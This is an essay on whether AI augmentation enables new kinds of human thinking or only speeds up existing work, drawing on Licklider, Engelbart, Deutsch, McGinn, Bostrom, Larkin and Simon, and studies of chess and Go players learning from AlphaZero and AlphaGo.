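# Whether human-AI augmentation makes new kinds of thinking possible or only speeds up existing work

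## What the question asks and why it matters

Suppose a policy researcher who used to spend a week drafting a report now drafts it in a day with an AI system, and a colleague uses the same system to answer a question that nobody could have answered before. The researcher has made a quantitative gain, meaning the same work done faster, more cheaply or in greater volume. The colleague has made a qualitative gain, meaning work that unaided people could not have done with any realistic amount of time, money and staff. Quantitative gains from AI are easy to find, but it is harder to say whether qualitative gains also occur and what might cause or prevent them.

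The question is about augmentation, in which a person and a tool work as one system and the person still takes part in the thinking. In automation, a machine does the whole task by itself. If an AI system proves a theorem on its own, mathematics has gained a proof, but nobody has yet thought in a new way. The boundary is blurry in practice, since a person who picks the problem and throws out bad attempts has contributed something. The distinction still matters because we can't infer what people can do with machines from evidence of what machines can do alone.

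### Licklider and Engelbart

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider drew a similar distinction in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), when getting one answer from a computer could take a week. He placed symbiosis between tools that merely extend a person's arm or eye and systems meant to run by themselves, where the remaining people do whatever proved infeasible to automate. His model was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can survive without the other. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. He hoped the partnership would "think as no human brain has ever thought".

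Licklider's evidence was mostly about speed. In the spring and summer of 1957 he kept a record of his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: looking things up, calculating, plotting graphs. He once had to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against noise, and no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. It took him several hours of calculation to put the data into comparable form, and then a few seconds to see what he needed. If a machine did all of that 85 per cent instantly, he would get through the same thinking between six and seven times as fast (1 ÷ 0.15), a large quantitative gain. But he also noticed, with some embarrassment, that clerical feasibility had largely decided which problems he attempted. Someone free of that constraint would choose different problems. He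 thought there were also some problems that people could not even formulate without a computer's help.

Licklider was willing to concede that machines would one day dominate thinking altogether, but guessed that humans and machines might have 15, 10, or 500 productive years of partnership before then.

Two years later, in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) defined augmentation to include faster comprehension and speedier solutions, but also solutions to problems that "before seemed insoluble". He did not try to separate these two kinds of gain, and they are hard to separate in his main example. An architect sits at a large screen and designs a building with the help of a computer, the "clerk". The clerk redraws the excavation as the architect changes it, fetches catalogue data, and computes that one window will reflect the sun onto the road between 6 and 6:30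 on midsummer mornings. A patient draughtsman could have worked out any of this by hand. The example does not show whether an architect who can try forty layouts in a morning ends up with buildings that no architect would otherwise have designed.

Engelbart's other main idea was that people, language, methods and tools form one system. He called it H-LAM/T, for a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he or she is trained. When such a system solves a hard problem, the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system, and changing one part can force changes in the rest. Engelbart imagined a typewriter that could copy passages from old drafts at the sweep of a stylus. Besides typing faster, its owner could write down thoughts in any order, sort them afterwards, and so keep track of a more complex argument. Engelbart also tried the opposite by tying a pencil to a brick, which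 made writing slow, large and tiring. He asked what records, calculations and careful written arguments a civilisation would have produced if it had only ever had pencils like that. The brick is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a tool's speed can affect what people try to think about.

Engelbart pointed out that anyone who functions well in a modern society is already heavily augmented. In the definitions above, "unaided" therefore has to describe people who have pencils, libraries, colleagues, spreadsheets and search engines, and who lack only AI.

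The Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts* dates Engelbart's original idea to 1951 and follows it to his 1968 demonstration. Carter and Nielsen (2017), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, trace its influence on Alan Kay at the research centre Xerox PARC and on Steve Jobs at Apple. They also describe a long competition for money and talent between researchers who wanted to augment people and researchers who wanted machines to take over whole intellectual tasks. They call the first aim cognitive transformation, which changes the concepts and operations a person thinks with, and the second cognitive outsourcing, in which a person gives a machine a problem and gets back an answer.

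Licklider gave computers a secondary role in recognising patterns and left the hypotheses to people. The AI systems of late 2026 no longer fit that division of labour. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) writes that a year earlier he doubted language models could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge. He changed his mind because they now solve important open problems in mathematics. AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on standard questions about future events, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. The philosopher Gus Skorburg (2026) reports in *Skill Issue* that when the mathematician Daniel Litt ran twenty of his own peer-reviewed papers through an AI reviewing tool, 272 of its 278 comments identified genuine issues.

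### Four meanings of "qualitatively new"

People who say that AI makes new kinds of thinking possible can mean at least four things, and an example of one often isn't an example of the others.

They may mean that AI has made some work feasible that was infeasible at any realistic budget. Alexander writes that hiring a team of superforecasters (people with exceptional records at prediction) to answer a question used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. Getting one such forecast from an AI system is cheaper and quicker. But a health ministry might want ten thousand of them, redone every morning. At $2,000 apiece, human forecasts would cost $20 million a day, and every answer would be weeks old on arrival. With AI, the ministry can now have forecasts it could not have had before, yet each question is of a familiar type, nobody has needed a new concept, and an official could follow the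 reasoning behind any single answer.

"New kinds of thinking" may mean doing the work with new concepts. Engelbart's example is a herder with twenty-seven sheep. Without numbers, the herder has to remember what each animal looks like and, when the flock seems small, picture them one at a time. With numbers, the herder remembers "twenty-seven" and counts now and then. Numbers give the herder a new way to think about a task that was already feasible.

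A third meaning is that the work answers questions nobody would have asked otherwise. For example, a historian might have an AI system sort parish registers in every way it can, and notice in one of the charts that baptisms in a certain village cluster on Tuesdays, which nobody had wondered about before. Once she has the question, she can answer it in an afternoon with one ledger and a pencil, using ideas that any historian has.

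Finally, they may mean that the work goes beyond what an unaided person can follow. For example, a school might buy a program to build its timetable. The deputy head used to make a workable one by hand every summer, so the task is neither new nor newly feasible, and it still uses the familiar concepts of lessons, rooms and teachers. The program's timetable is slightly better, but nobody can explain why chemistry has moved to Thursday, except to say that this arrangement scored highest of the several million the program tried.

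We use feasibility as the working definition of a qualitative gain because we can at least estimate what a team without AI would have needed. It is much harder to establish that a concept is really new or that nobody would ever have asked a question. We also consider the other three meanings, since work can fail the feasibility test and still be new in a way that someone cares about.

The test is vague only in the word "realistic". The writer Dan Davies (2026), in *the research centaur*, describes management conference papers that used a language model to extract the "problem statements" from thousands of start-up pitch decks, then ran ordinary regressions on the results. An assistant who needs ten minutes per deck could read five thousand of them in about five months, so the gain is quantitative, even if nobody would have bothered before. A case reported by Skorburg is harder to classify.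 The economists Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro used an AI workflow to check 4,452 replication packages, the data and code that authors supply so that others can reproduce their results, and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of them. If a careful economist needs a week for each package, the job would take one person about ninety years and require roughly ten million dollars in salaries. A rich foundation could have paid for that, so on a strict reading the work was feasible without AI. But anyone who thinks a realistic budget for checking old papers is one million dollars will conclude that it wasn't.

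### Why macrostrategy needs more than speed

Much of the interest in this question comes from people who work on macrostrategy, the study of which large choices most affect humanity's long-term future. Its topics include how a rapid, AI-driven acceleration of technology might unfold, how to govern resources in space, which global problems deserve priority, and what a good outcome for civilisation would look like. These questions draw on philosophy, economics, politics and computer science, and researchers often can't check their conclusions against reality. According to *Macrostrategy research*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, probably only dozens of people do this work full-time with AI in mind. The guide credits earlier macrostrategy researchers with getting AI companies to consider the moral status of AI systems.

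Forethought is one of the few organisations devoted to macrostrategy. Max Dalton, Will MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar founded it, and work began in mid-2024. They plan to keep it small, hiring from "the handful of people" with the best records on hard questions about AI futures. The field is too small to divide into specialities as chemistry does. If AI let fifty macrostrategists do the work of five hundred, that would be a very welcome quantitative gain.

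AI may speed up events as well as thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They first consider the case in which every historical process accelerates equally, so that the same events would happen sooner and the course of history would not change. If AI makes consequential decisions arrive *a* times as fast and makes people think *b* times as fast, the amount of thought available for each decision is multiplied by *b*/*a*. That amount stays the same if both speed up tenfold, but it falls to three tenths if decisions arrive ten times as fast and people think only three times as fast.

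MacAskill and Moorhouse think lagging behind is more likely, because people and institutions are hard to speed up. They imagine the Cuban Missile Crisis happening ten times faster. It would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

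Speed may still be useful. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect progress to be fastest in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, and slower where researchers must wait for expensive experiments. Macrostrategy is nearly all reasoning, so its researchers might outpace at least some of the technologies they worry about. Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* includes a case for building AI tools that improve judgement and coordination early, because even small speedups could be decisive. In terms of the ratio, *b* would rise before *a* does. But even if strategists wrote ten times as many memos, decisions would still be limited by how fast ministers can read them.

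Another reason to want more than speed is that the present methods may be the wrong ones. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the course of AI increasingly depends on politics, geopolitics, the economy and culture, where the methods that worked for forecasting technical progress either do not apply or give wrong answers. Her main evidence is *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier set of predictions that was mostly right about technology but mostly wrong about politics and culture. One set of predictions is weak evidence, but if she is right, running the same methods a hundred times faster would mostly produce wrong answers sooner. It is also unclear whether the new AI forecasters fill this gap. Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the open challenges. These estimate how one event would change the chances of another, which a strategist needs to know when choosing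 between two policies.

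## Whether thinking can differ in kind and not only in speed

A researcher with a hundred times as long to think might give up a wrong method and find a better one. If people lack only time, any qualitative gain from AI, however impressive, is a very large speedup. The physicist David Deutsch argues that people lack only time and memory. Several philosophers think instead that there are some thoughts humans can never have, no matter how long they try.

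### The case that only speed and memory matter

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing analysed what a clerk does when calculating by fixed rules with a pencil and unlimited paper, and described a machine that does the same. As far as anyone knows, the clerk could compute by hand anything a computer can, given enough time, including everything a language model does. If a model performs a trillion multiplications for each word and the clerk does one every ten seconds, the first word would take the clerk about 300,000 years.

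Deutsch makes a stronger claim in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He thinks that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be understood at all. He was answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality may be beyond our brains in the way that quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The key passage appears in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, an online discussion of the book, and Deutsch gave a longer version to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in Patel's *David Deutsch*. The argument goes roughly like this:

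1. Brains are universal computers. Apart from limits of speed and memory, a brain can run any program that any other object can run.
2. People can add speed and memory from outside. They have done it with pencil and paper for centuries, and now they do it with computers.
3. Suppose some alien mind had an advantage that no amount of added speed or memory could make up for. Part of the world would then be explicable only to that mind. Deutsch regards this as an appeal to the supernatural, no better than a belief in Persephone and the other Greek gods.
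4. So nothing that another mind can understand is permanently beyond people.

Deutsch argues that even if the alien's brain contained a special organ for concepts we lack, that organ could only be another computer, exchanging signals with the rest of the brain. Engineers could in principle build a device that computes the same signals and attach it to a human being. He likewise holds that an AI that can really explain things would be a person, with the same reach as other people, and that anything less is a tool. After the release of ChatGPT, he said in Naval's *The Deutsch Files I* that his view was fundamentally unchanged.

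Patel pointed out that more than a fifth of Americans score at the lowest level in a national literacy survey, where adding up a bank deposit slip is too hard, and asked Deutsch whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch answered that for nearly all of them the obstacle is what they have learned, which he calls software. Someone who thinks in terms of pride and fear rather than logic would first have to absorb a good deal of another civilisation's culture. This is a large concession, because it means that two people with equally good brains can differ enormously in what they are able to think this year if they start with different concepts, although Deutsch denies that the difference has to last.

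Critics mostly reject the step from being able to compute something to understanding it. One commenter in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* says that, with an infinite notebook and infinite time, he could probably compute a certain value of the Ackermann function, which turns small numbers into extremely large ones, but would still have nothing to say about the result. He thinks understanding something means fitting it into a picture of the world and being able to do things with it. Another commenter recalls that, as a small child, they could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic without any idea why anyone would want to.

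Deutsch quotes Einstein as saying "My pencil and I are more clever than I." That second commenter also argues that, if so, the extra cleverness belongs to Einstein and the pencil together. Engelbart said the same of his architect and computer and did not see it as a problem. It becomes a problem when the person only follows instructions, like Turing's clerk, who would take 300,000 years to compute a language model's first word and might have no idea what it was about.

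Deutsch's defenders reply, fairly, that he never equated computing with explaining, and that this is why he needs a separate argument about the supernatural. But then his conclusion depends mostly on that argument, which looks like the weakest part of his case. "Explicable only to superhumans" does not mean "inexplicable", so a theory could involve nothing supernatural and still be too hard for humans to understand.

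### Problems that may lie outside human understanding

The philosopher Colin McGinn holds that view about consciousness. In *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?*, McGinn (1989) calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, even though electrons exist. McGinn also imagines a creature whose every idea is a copy of something it has perceived. It could notice that ice melts and wonder why, but it could never arrive at the simple explanation physics gives, because it could not think of atoms.

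McGinn thinks that people are in this creature's position when they ask how the brain produces consciousness. Some natural property of the brain must be responsible, but when we look inward we find only the conscious states, not how they depend on nerve cells. He also argues that a full theory of how brains give rise to experiences would cover a bat's experiences. Anybody who understood the theory would then understand what perceiving by echo is like, which he doubts any human could do.

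He admits that a long history of failure is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". Even if he is right, the argument about bats depends on something peculiar to consciousness: we seem to need the experience to have the concept. It gives no reason to think that people are incapable of answering questions about economics or the governance of space.

The linguist Noam Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, says it is a "truism" for anyone who accepts modern biology that there are limits to what human minds can understand. The genes that let us grow arms and legs also stop us from growing wings, and he sees no reason why minds should be different. Rats never learn to run a maze based on prime numbers, however much training they get. People can't navigate as ants and bees do, though Chomsky adds that we can sometimes duplicate the feat with sophisticated instruments.

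The main reply to claims that human thought has fixed limits is that they usually concern a single brain working without instruments or colleagues (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020, *The end of science?*). People can't see ultraviolet light, but they can look at a picture from a detector that responds to it. No scientist could model the climate in their head, and probably no single physicist understands every detail of how the Higgs boson was found, but physicists understand it collectively. People can keep combining instruments, notations and colleagues in new ways. Boudry and colleagues therefore argue that anyone who calls a problem a permanent mystery should have to show that no possible combination of aids would bring us closer to solving it. They expect any limit to appear as progress becoming gradually harder rather than stopping abruptly.

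They also distinguish having a correct theory from being able to picture what it describes. Mathematicians can work out that a tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube, has 24 faces and 32 edges, but probably none of them can picture one. Satellite navigation depends on the curvature of space-time, which physicists cannot picture as easily as a falling apple. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, had already used this distinction against McGinn. Our bewilderment at a problem is poor evidence that we can't find the right theory.

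That seems correct, and it removes much of the support for McGinn's pessimism, but much of Chomsky's position survives. Boudry and colleagues accept that science could keep progressing beyond what humans can comprehend. Chomsky thinks this already happened in the seventeenth century. Newton considered it absurd that one body should act on another across empty space, and he never found a mechanism that satisfied him. Later physicists got used to the idea. They gave up on making sense of the world in the old way and settled for theories that made sense. People working with AI may often face the same choice when a theory predicts well but nobody finds it intelligible.

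It is also unclear which side should carry the burden of proof. The pessimists could never prove that every possible aid to thought would fail, even if they were right, because nobody can survey them all. The optimists can cite many mysteries that people eventually solved, but such a list would leave out any problem that no human could even formulate.

Unlike rats, which cannot follow written instructions, people can follow any that are clear enough, including instructions for finding prime numbers. If our ancestors crossed a threshold when they gained this ability, the gap between rats and people is not evidence of a similar gap between people and something else. This may be the most useful point in Deutsch's argument, and it holds even if his claims about explanation are wrong.

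### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also relies on comparisons with animals. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three ways a mind could greatly exceed ours, and *Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading group on the book, summarizes them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and works best on tasks that can be divided into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, even if it is no better or faster than they are at everything else.

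The reading group illustrates these differences with the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone who thinks and types ten times as fast finds it ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching at once find it only a bit sooner than one. It is hard to say what being ten times better in quality would mean. The reading group's organiser also suspects that a fast enough mind could do anything a collective can, by doing the parts and trying different approaches one after another. If so, only quality could amount to a difference in kind.

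Quality is also the hardest of the three to define. *Quality superintelligence*, a short encyclopedia entry by Pablo and Leo, describes a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent", which repeats the word that needs explaining. Bostrom's comparisons help a little more. Besides comparing people with animals, he compares people who have a certain mental capacity with people who lack it. A tone-deaf listener, for example, misses the tune rather than hearing it late, although he could work out from the score where it goes up and down. Bostrom (2009) had suggested in *Superintelligence*, an earlier essay with the same title as the book, that "qualitative" advantages might matter more than processing power and memory.

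Bostrom's own chapter contains the main reply to the idea that quality of thinking is distinct from speed. He distinguishes what a mind can do directly from what it can do indirectly, by first building something better suited to the job. A mind that is only fast could use its extra time to design a mind of higher quality, so all three forms could eventually do the same things indirectly. In the same way, the tone-deaf listener could, with enough patience, build a machine that recognises tunes.

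One participant in the reading group counted important discoveries in several published lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. The number of scientists grew about as fast, so the total number of discoveries hardly changed. Such lists are a crude measure, since their compilers may pick a similar number for every decade. The participant blames the decline on the way science is organised. Another participant, a physicist who works on graphene, thinks the problems have become harder. The first prize-winning experiment on graphene needed a flake of the material and a few wires, but a few years later a publishable one needed a spotless stack of several layers with wires in exactly the right places. Neither explanation gives reason to expect that adding more thinkers of the same kind will soon produce a better kind of thinking.

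### Why the same facts can be easy or hopeless

Two thinkers with the same facts and rules of inference can still need very different amounts of work. The psychologist Jill Larkin and the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon explain how in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (1987). They call two representations informationally equivalent if everything in each can be inferred from the other. The representations are also computationally equivalent if whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is quick and easy to infer from the other. A page of sentences and a diagram can easily be informationally equivalent without being computationally equivalent.

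Their simplest example is a problem from elementary physics. A weight hangs from one end of a rope that runs over pulley A, and the other end helps hold up a second weight. Pulley A hangs from another rope, which runs over pulley B, then down under pulley C and up to the ceiling. Pulley B hangs from the ceiling, and pulley C holds up the rest of the second weight. If nothing moves, how many times heavier is the second weight than the first?

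Everyone Larkin and Simon watched try this drew a sketch on paper. With a sketch, it isn't hard. If the first weight is 1, its rope pulls down with a force of 1 on each side of pulley A, so the other rope has to hold 2. That rope lifts pulley C on both sides, which makes 4, and the first rope adds another 1, so the second weight is five times as heavy as the first.

To measure the difference, Larkin and Simon wrote the problem as a list of short formal statements and traced the steps of a solver who could only read through the list. The solution took seven inferences. Each needed facts from different parts of the list, and the solver had to read the whole list to make sure that no other rope supported a weight. In total, the solver looked at items 138 times. Larkin and Simon then labelled the same facts by their position in a diagram. The facts for each inference were now in the same place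 or adjacent places, so the solver hardly had to search.

Going from 138 looks to a handful is more than an ordinary gain in speed, because the gap widens as problems grow. With ten times as many ropes and pulleys, a solver using the list makes about ten times as many inferences and reads a list ten times as long for each, which is about a hundred times the work. A solver using the diagram does about ten times the work. A person also has to remember earlier results while searching for the next fact. At some size the list becomes unworkable for a person, even though it contains all the information.

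A diagram is useful only to someone who has learned to read it, and learning takes time. Physics professors complain that their students refuse to draw diagrams, and Larkin and Simon suggest that the students have never learned how to reach physical conclusions from them. Similarly, an experienced chess player sees an open file, a line of empty squares running towards the opponent, where a beginner sees only some empty squares.

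According to *Informational Equivalence but Computational Differences?* (2024), Simon hoped to explain differences between forms of representation entirely by how easily people can draw conclusions from them. If he was right, a new notation only makes it easier to reach conclusions that were already available. That ease can determine whether anyone ever reaches them, though Deutsch's critics might find this explanation unsatisfying. The histories of notations that changed a science, discussed in the next section, are partly about how much this ease matters.

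### When speed is enough and when it isn't

Suppose a host wants to seat sixty guests at two large tables so that no two people who have quarrelled share a table. Each guest can go to either table, so there are 2<sup>60</sup> possible plans, or a little over a billion billion. If the host knows no better way than to try every plan, doing so at one plan a second would take about 37 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. A million machines that each test a billion plans a second would take about 19 minutes.

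The thinking hasn't changed, because the machines check each plan just as the host would, and anyone could follow any step. Speed alone has made a hopeless task feasible, and it now takes less time than laying the tables. Mass searches by AI agents, discussed later, may do the same for some tasks in research.

If the host invites a hundred guests, there are 2<sup>100</sup> plans, and the same million machines need about 40 million years. Buying more machines hardly helps, because each extra guest doubles the number of plans, so doubling the machines lets the host invite only one more person. To finish within a year, the host would need about 40 trillion machines.

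A much better method is for the host to seat any one guest at the first table, everyone who has quarrelled with that guest at the second, everyone who has quarrelled with those people at the first, and so on. When the chain runs out, the host starts again with anyone who still has no seat. If this ever puts the same person at both tables, no plan will work. With a list of the quarrels and a pencil, a host could seat a hundred guests this way in an afternoon.

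The machines and the host with a pencil have the same information. The better method avoids nearly all the work because it never compares whole plans, so someone who has thought of it can do more with a pencil than a million machines can do without it. Some thresholds can be crossed only with an idea like this, and people don't always find one. If the host adds a third table, for example, no known method stays quick for every large party, and there may not be one.

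Counting the possible cases is therefore a bad way to prove that people could not have done something without AI. A host with a pencil could not check every case for sixty guests, but could solve the problem easily with the right idea. To judge whether unaided people could have done a piece of work, we have to estimate whether they would have found a shortcut, which is much harder than estimating how many hours it would take to try everything. Speed can also help people find the shortcut. A researcher who can test a hundred half-formed methods in a day may stumble on one that works, which is a small case of Bostrom's indirect reach.

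Universality implies that a person with a pencil and unlimited time could compute anything an AI system computes and, if Deutsch is right about explanation, could also come to understand it. But he allows that many travelling-salesman problems, which ask for the shortest route through a set of cities, would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. A mathematician has perhaps forty working years, and a government department may have only until the next budget. What they can do in that time depends on how fast they work, but also on which ideas they already have and how long new ones take to learn. An idea that took an enormous search to find may be quite simple to use.

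## New concepts that people can learn from machines

A person who learns a good idea that a machine found through an enormous search can keep using it without the machine. A Go player who asks a computer for the best move gets one move, but a player who learns a better way to judge positions can use it in every later game. Carter and Nielsen introduced the terms "cognitive outsourcing" for the first and "cognitive transformation" for the second.

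### A tool for making fonts bolder

The main example in Carter and Nielsen's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* is a tool for designing fonts. A 64-by-64-pixel picture of one letter takes 4,096 numbers to describe. James Wexler trained a neural network on more than 50,000 fonts until it could roughly rebuild such pictures from 40 numbers. Changing the 40 numbers changes the font, but none of them is labelled "boldness".

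To get a control for boldness, the user picks some fonts that are bold and some that aren't. The tool averages the 40 numbers within each group and subtracts the non-bold averages from the bold ones. The result is a list of 40 differences, which Carter and Nielsen call the bolding vector. Adding a little of it to any font's numbers makes that font slightly bolder, and adding more makes it bolder still. The same subtraction works for italics or serifs. Users can make their own control by choosing five to ten examples for each group.

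When the font tool makes a capital A bolder, it moves the crossbar down and thickens the inner edges more slowly than the outer ones. This keeps the hole at the top open and the letter legible, whereas simply thickening every edge would soon fill the hole in. Professional designers make the same adjustments. The tool's network learned this rule from examples, without anyone programming it in.

The tool also has plenty of flaws. Many of its capital Qs have no tail, and very bold letters get rough edges and start to lose their serifs. Designers embolden serif and sans-serif fonts in different ways, so there is no reason to expect one vector to suit both. A similar control meant to add a smile to photographs of faces also made the faces look more feminine, because more women than men were smiling in the training pictures.

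Carter and Nielsen claim that users gain a new operation to think with. Experienced Photoshop users, for example, think of applying the clone stamp to a certain layer, which nobody could have thought before there were clone stamps and layers. Similarly, a designer with the font tool might wonder how a typeface would look with half as much serif. But the rule about the hole in the A remains implicit in the network, so a user could produce well-made As without noticing why they look right. Carter and Nielsen concede this and say that a better tool would make such principles explicit. They did not test what users had learned.

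### Feynman diagrams and the abacus

Their historical case is quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact. Julian Schwinger, Shin'ichirō Tomonaga and Richard Feynman independently developed versions of it in the 1940s. Schwinger and Tomonaga used algebra familiar to other physicists, while Feynman drew diagrams of particle interactions. Schwinger's presentation at a 1948 workshop won immediate acclaim, but Feynman's mystified the audience.

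The two approaches are mathematically equivalent, but physicists gradually found Feynman's more powerful. Peers elsewhere thought Schwinger's students at Harvard were at a disadvantage and suspected them of secretly using Feynman diagrams. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann, who once lived in Schwinger's house for a semester, liked to say that he had searched every room but a locked one for the diagrams and found none.

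Feynman's diagrams and Schwinger's method contain the same information, but the diagrams make it much easier to use. Larkin and Simon measured the same kind of difference with their ropes and pulleys. Even if the diagrams only saved time, they could change what physicists work on, because physicists choose problems partly by how long the calculations will take. Quick trials can miss this kind of benefit. A vote in 1948, for example, would have gone to Schwinger. Feynman invented the diagrams without a machine, so they are not evidence that machines can invent such notations.

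A concept can also be new to nearly everyone but already familiar to a few experts. In an essay on the website Cognitive Medium, Nielsen describes the private mental pictures that experts use and rarely teach. The mathematician Andy Gleason imagined the elements of a group arranging themselves into circles, but said he would never tell students that. Nielsen built a prototype program around a picture he uses to think about motion along a line. Some other physicists told him they already thought that way, and he accepts that the prototype's elements are new to most people but not to everyone. A machine that spread such pictures would be very useful for teaching, but it would not add to what humanity as a whole can think.

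The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Cognitive Artifacts* (2019) explains how the mathematical biologist David Krakauer sorts tools by what happens when they are taken away. He calls the abacus and Arabic numerals complementary, because people can internalise them and then think better without the object. He calls satellite navigation and pocket calculators competitive, because they help while we use them, but our own sense of direction or mental arithmetic gets no better and may get worse.

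The font tool might make a new kind of thinking possible, or it might only speed up existing work. A researcher could test this by letting people use it for a month, taking it away, and asking them to draw a bold A by hand.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The most direct test of whether people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became far stronger than any human by playing against itself, without training on human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues still found many human chess concepts encoded in its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that were in the network but not in human play, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

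AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into thousands of internal numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction among those numbers, much like the bolding vector. The user could say which fonts were bold, but nobody knew what AlphaZero's concepts were, so nobody could sort positions by whether they had them.

Schut and colleagues got around this by using AlphaZero's own ratings of possible moves. The program chooses a move by searching through continuations, and it rates one line of play above the others. Let z⁺ be the internal numbers at some step of the top-rated line, and z⁻ the numbers at the same step of a worse one. They looked for a direction v such that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step, because something consistently more present in the better line may be part of the reason AlphaZero chose it. Many directions can satisfy this condition, so they took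 the one with the smallest total weight, which tends to involve few of the internal numbers. To favour advanced ideas, they used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, chose different moves.

They then tested whether each candidate concept could be taught. For each one, they found positions that illustrated it and took an earlier, weaker copy of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on less than a fifth of them. They trained the weaker copy on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. To check that a concept helped more than general practice, they also trained copies on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and these copies improved much less. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

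The second screen tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues compared the network's internal patterns on AlphaZero's own games with its patterns on grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if they could rebuild it more accurately from the first set of patterns than from the second, which removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the first screen. Out of a thousand candidates, about 24 would survive the first screen and 17 or 18 would survive both. The novelty screen relies on moves that people played, so an idea that grandmasters had often considered and rejected could still pass as new.

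The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
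|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 13 of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 of 51 (47 per cent). In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further forward, which tempts Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. Black's pawn move leaves a weakness near the king, and a few moves later White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. Chess players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but they did not combine them like this. One grandmaster called an idea from the same concept "useful" but "not natural".

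The sample is tiny, and Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. The grandmasters improved on eight of 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two. They gained an average of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls that average 0.85 imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement is probably still more than luck, but it is much less certain than the reported error suggests.

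It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. They may only have learned to look for stranger moves than usual. Schut and colleagues reasonably think this is less likely with players who search for hidden ideas all the time, but they could have tested this. They compared concept training with practice on random positions when they taught the weaker copy of AlphaZero, but made no such comparison with the grandmasters. If two of the grandmasters had studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and improved just as much, the gain would have had little to do with the particular concepts.

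### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Go offers far more data than four grandmasters can, but the data don't come from a controlled experiment. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. *Learning to Play* (2026) quotes the European champion Fan Hui on move 37 of the second game, which was so odd that many players thought someone had put the stone in the wrong place. AlphaGo's data indicated that a human would hardly consider the move. Professionals gained access to programs of similar strength from 2017 and began to study with them.

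*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines 5.8 million moves in professional Go games played between 1950 and 2021, covering the first sixty moves of each game. Each move's score is 100 minus the number of percentage points by which it lowers the player's chance of winning, compared with the best move found by the Go program KataGo. By this measure, the quality of play hardly changed from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply.

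They also recorded how early each game departed from every sequence in the earlier games. This point normally comes later over time, because the stock of known sequences keeps growing, but after 2016 it suddenly began to come earlier. Before then, the first novel move in a game was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and these novel moves by 1.11, so novel moves were only about 0.09 points worse.

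Players might only have memorised the machine's moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed every move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40 per cent of the total, and the rest had still improved.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99 per cent of games have reached a sequence that nobody had played before, yet moves 21 to 50 also improved.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's best line, where a memorised sequence would be no help. These improved as well.
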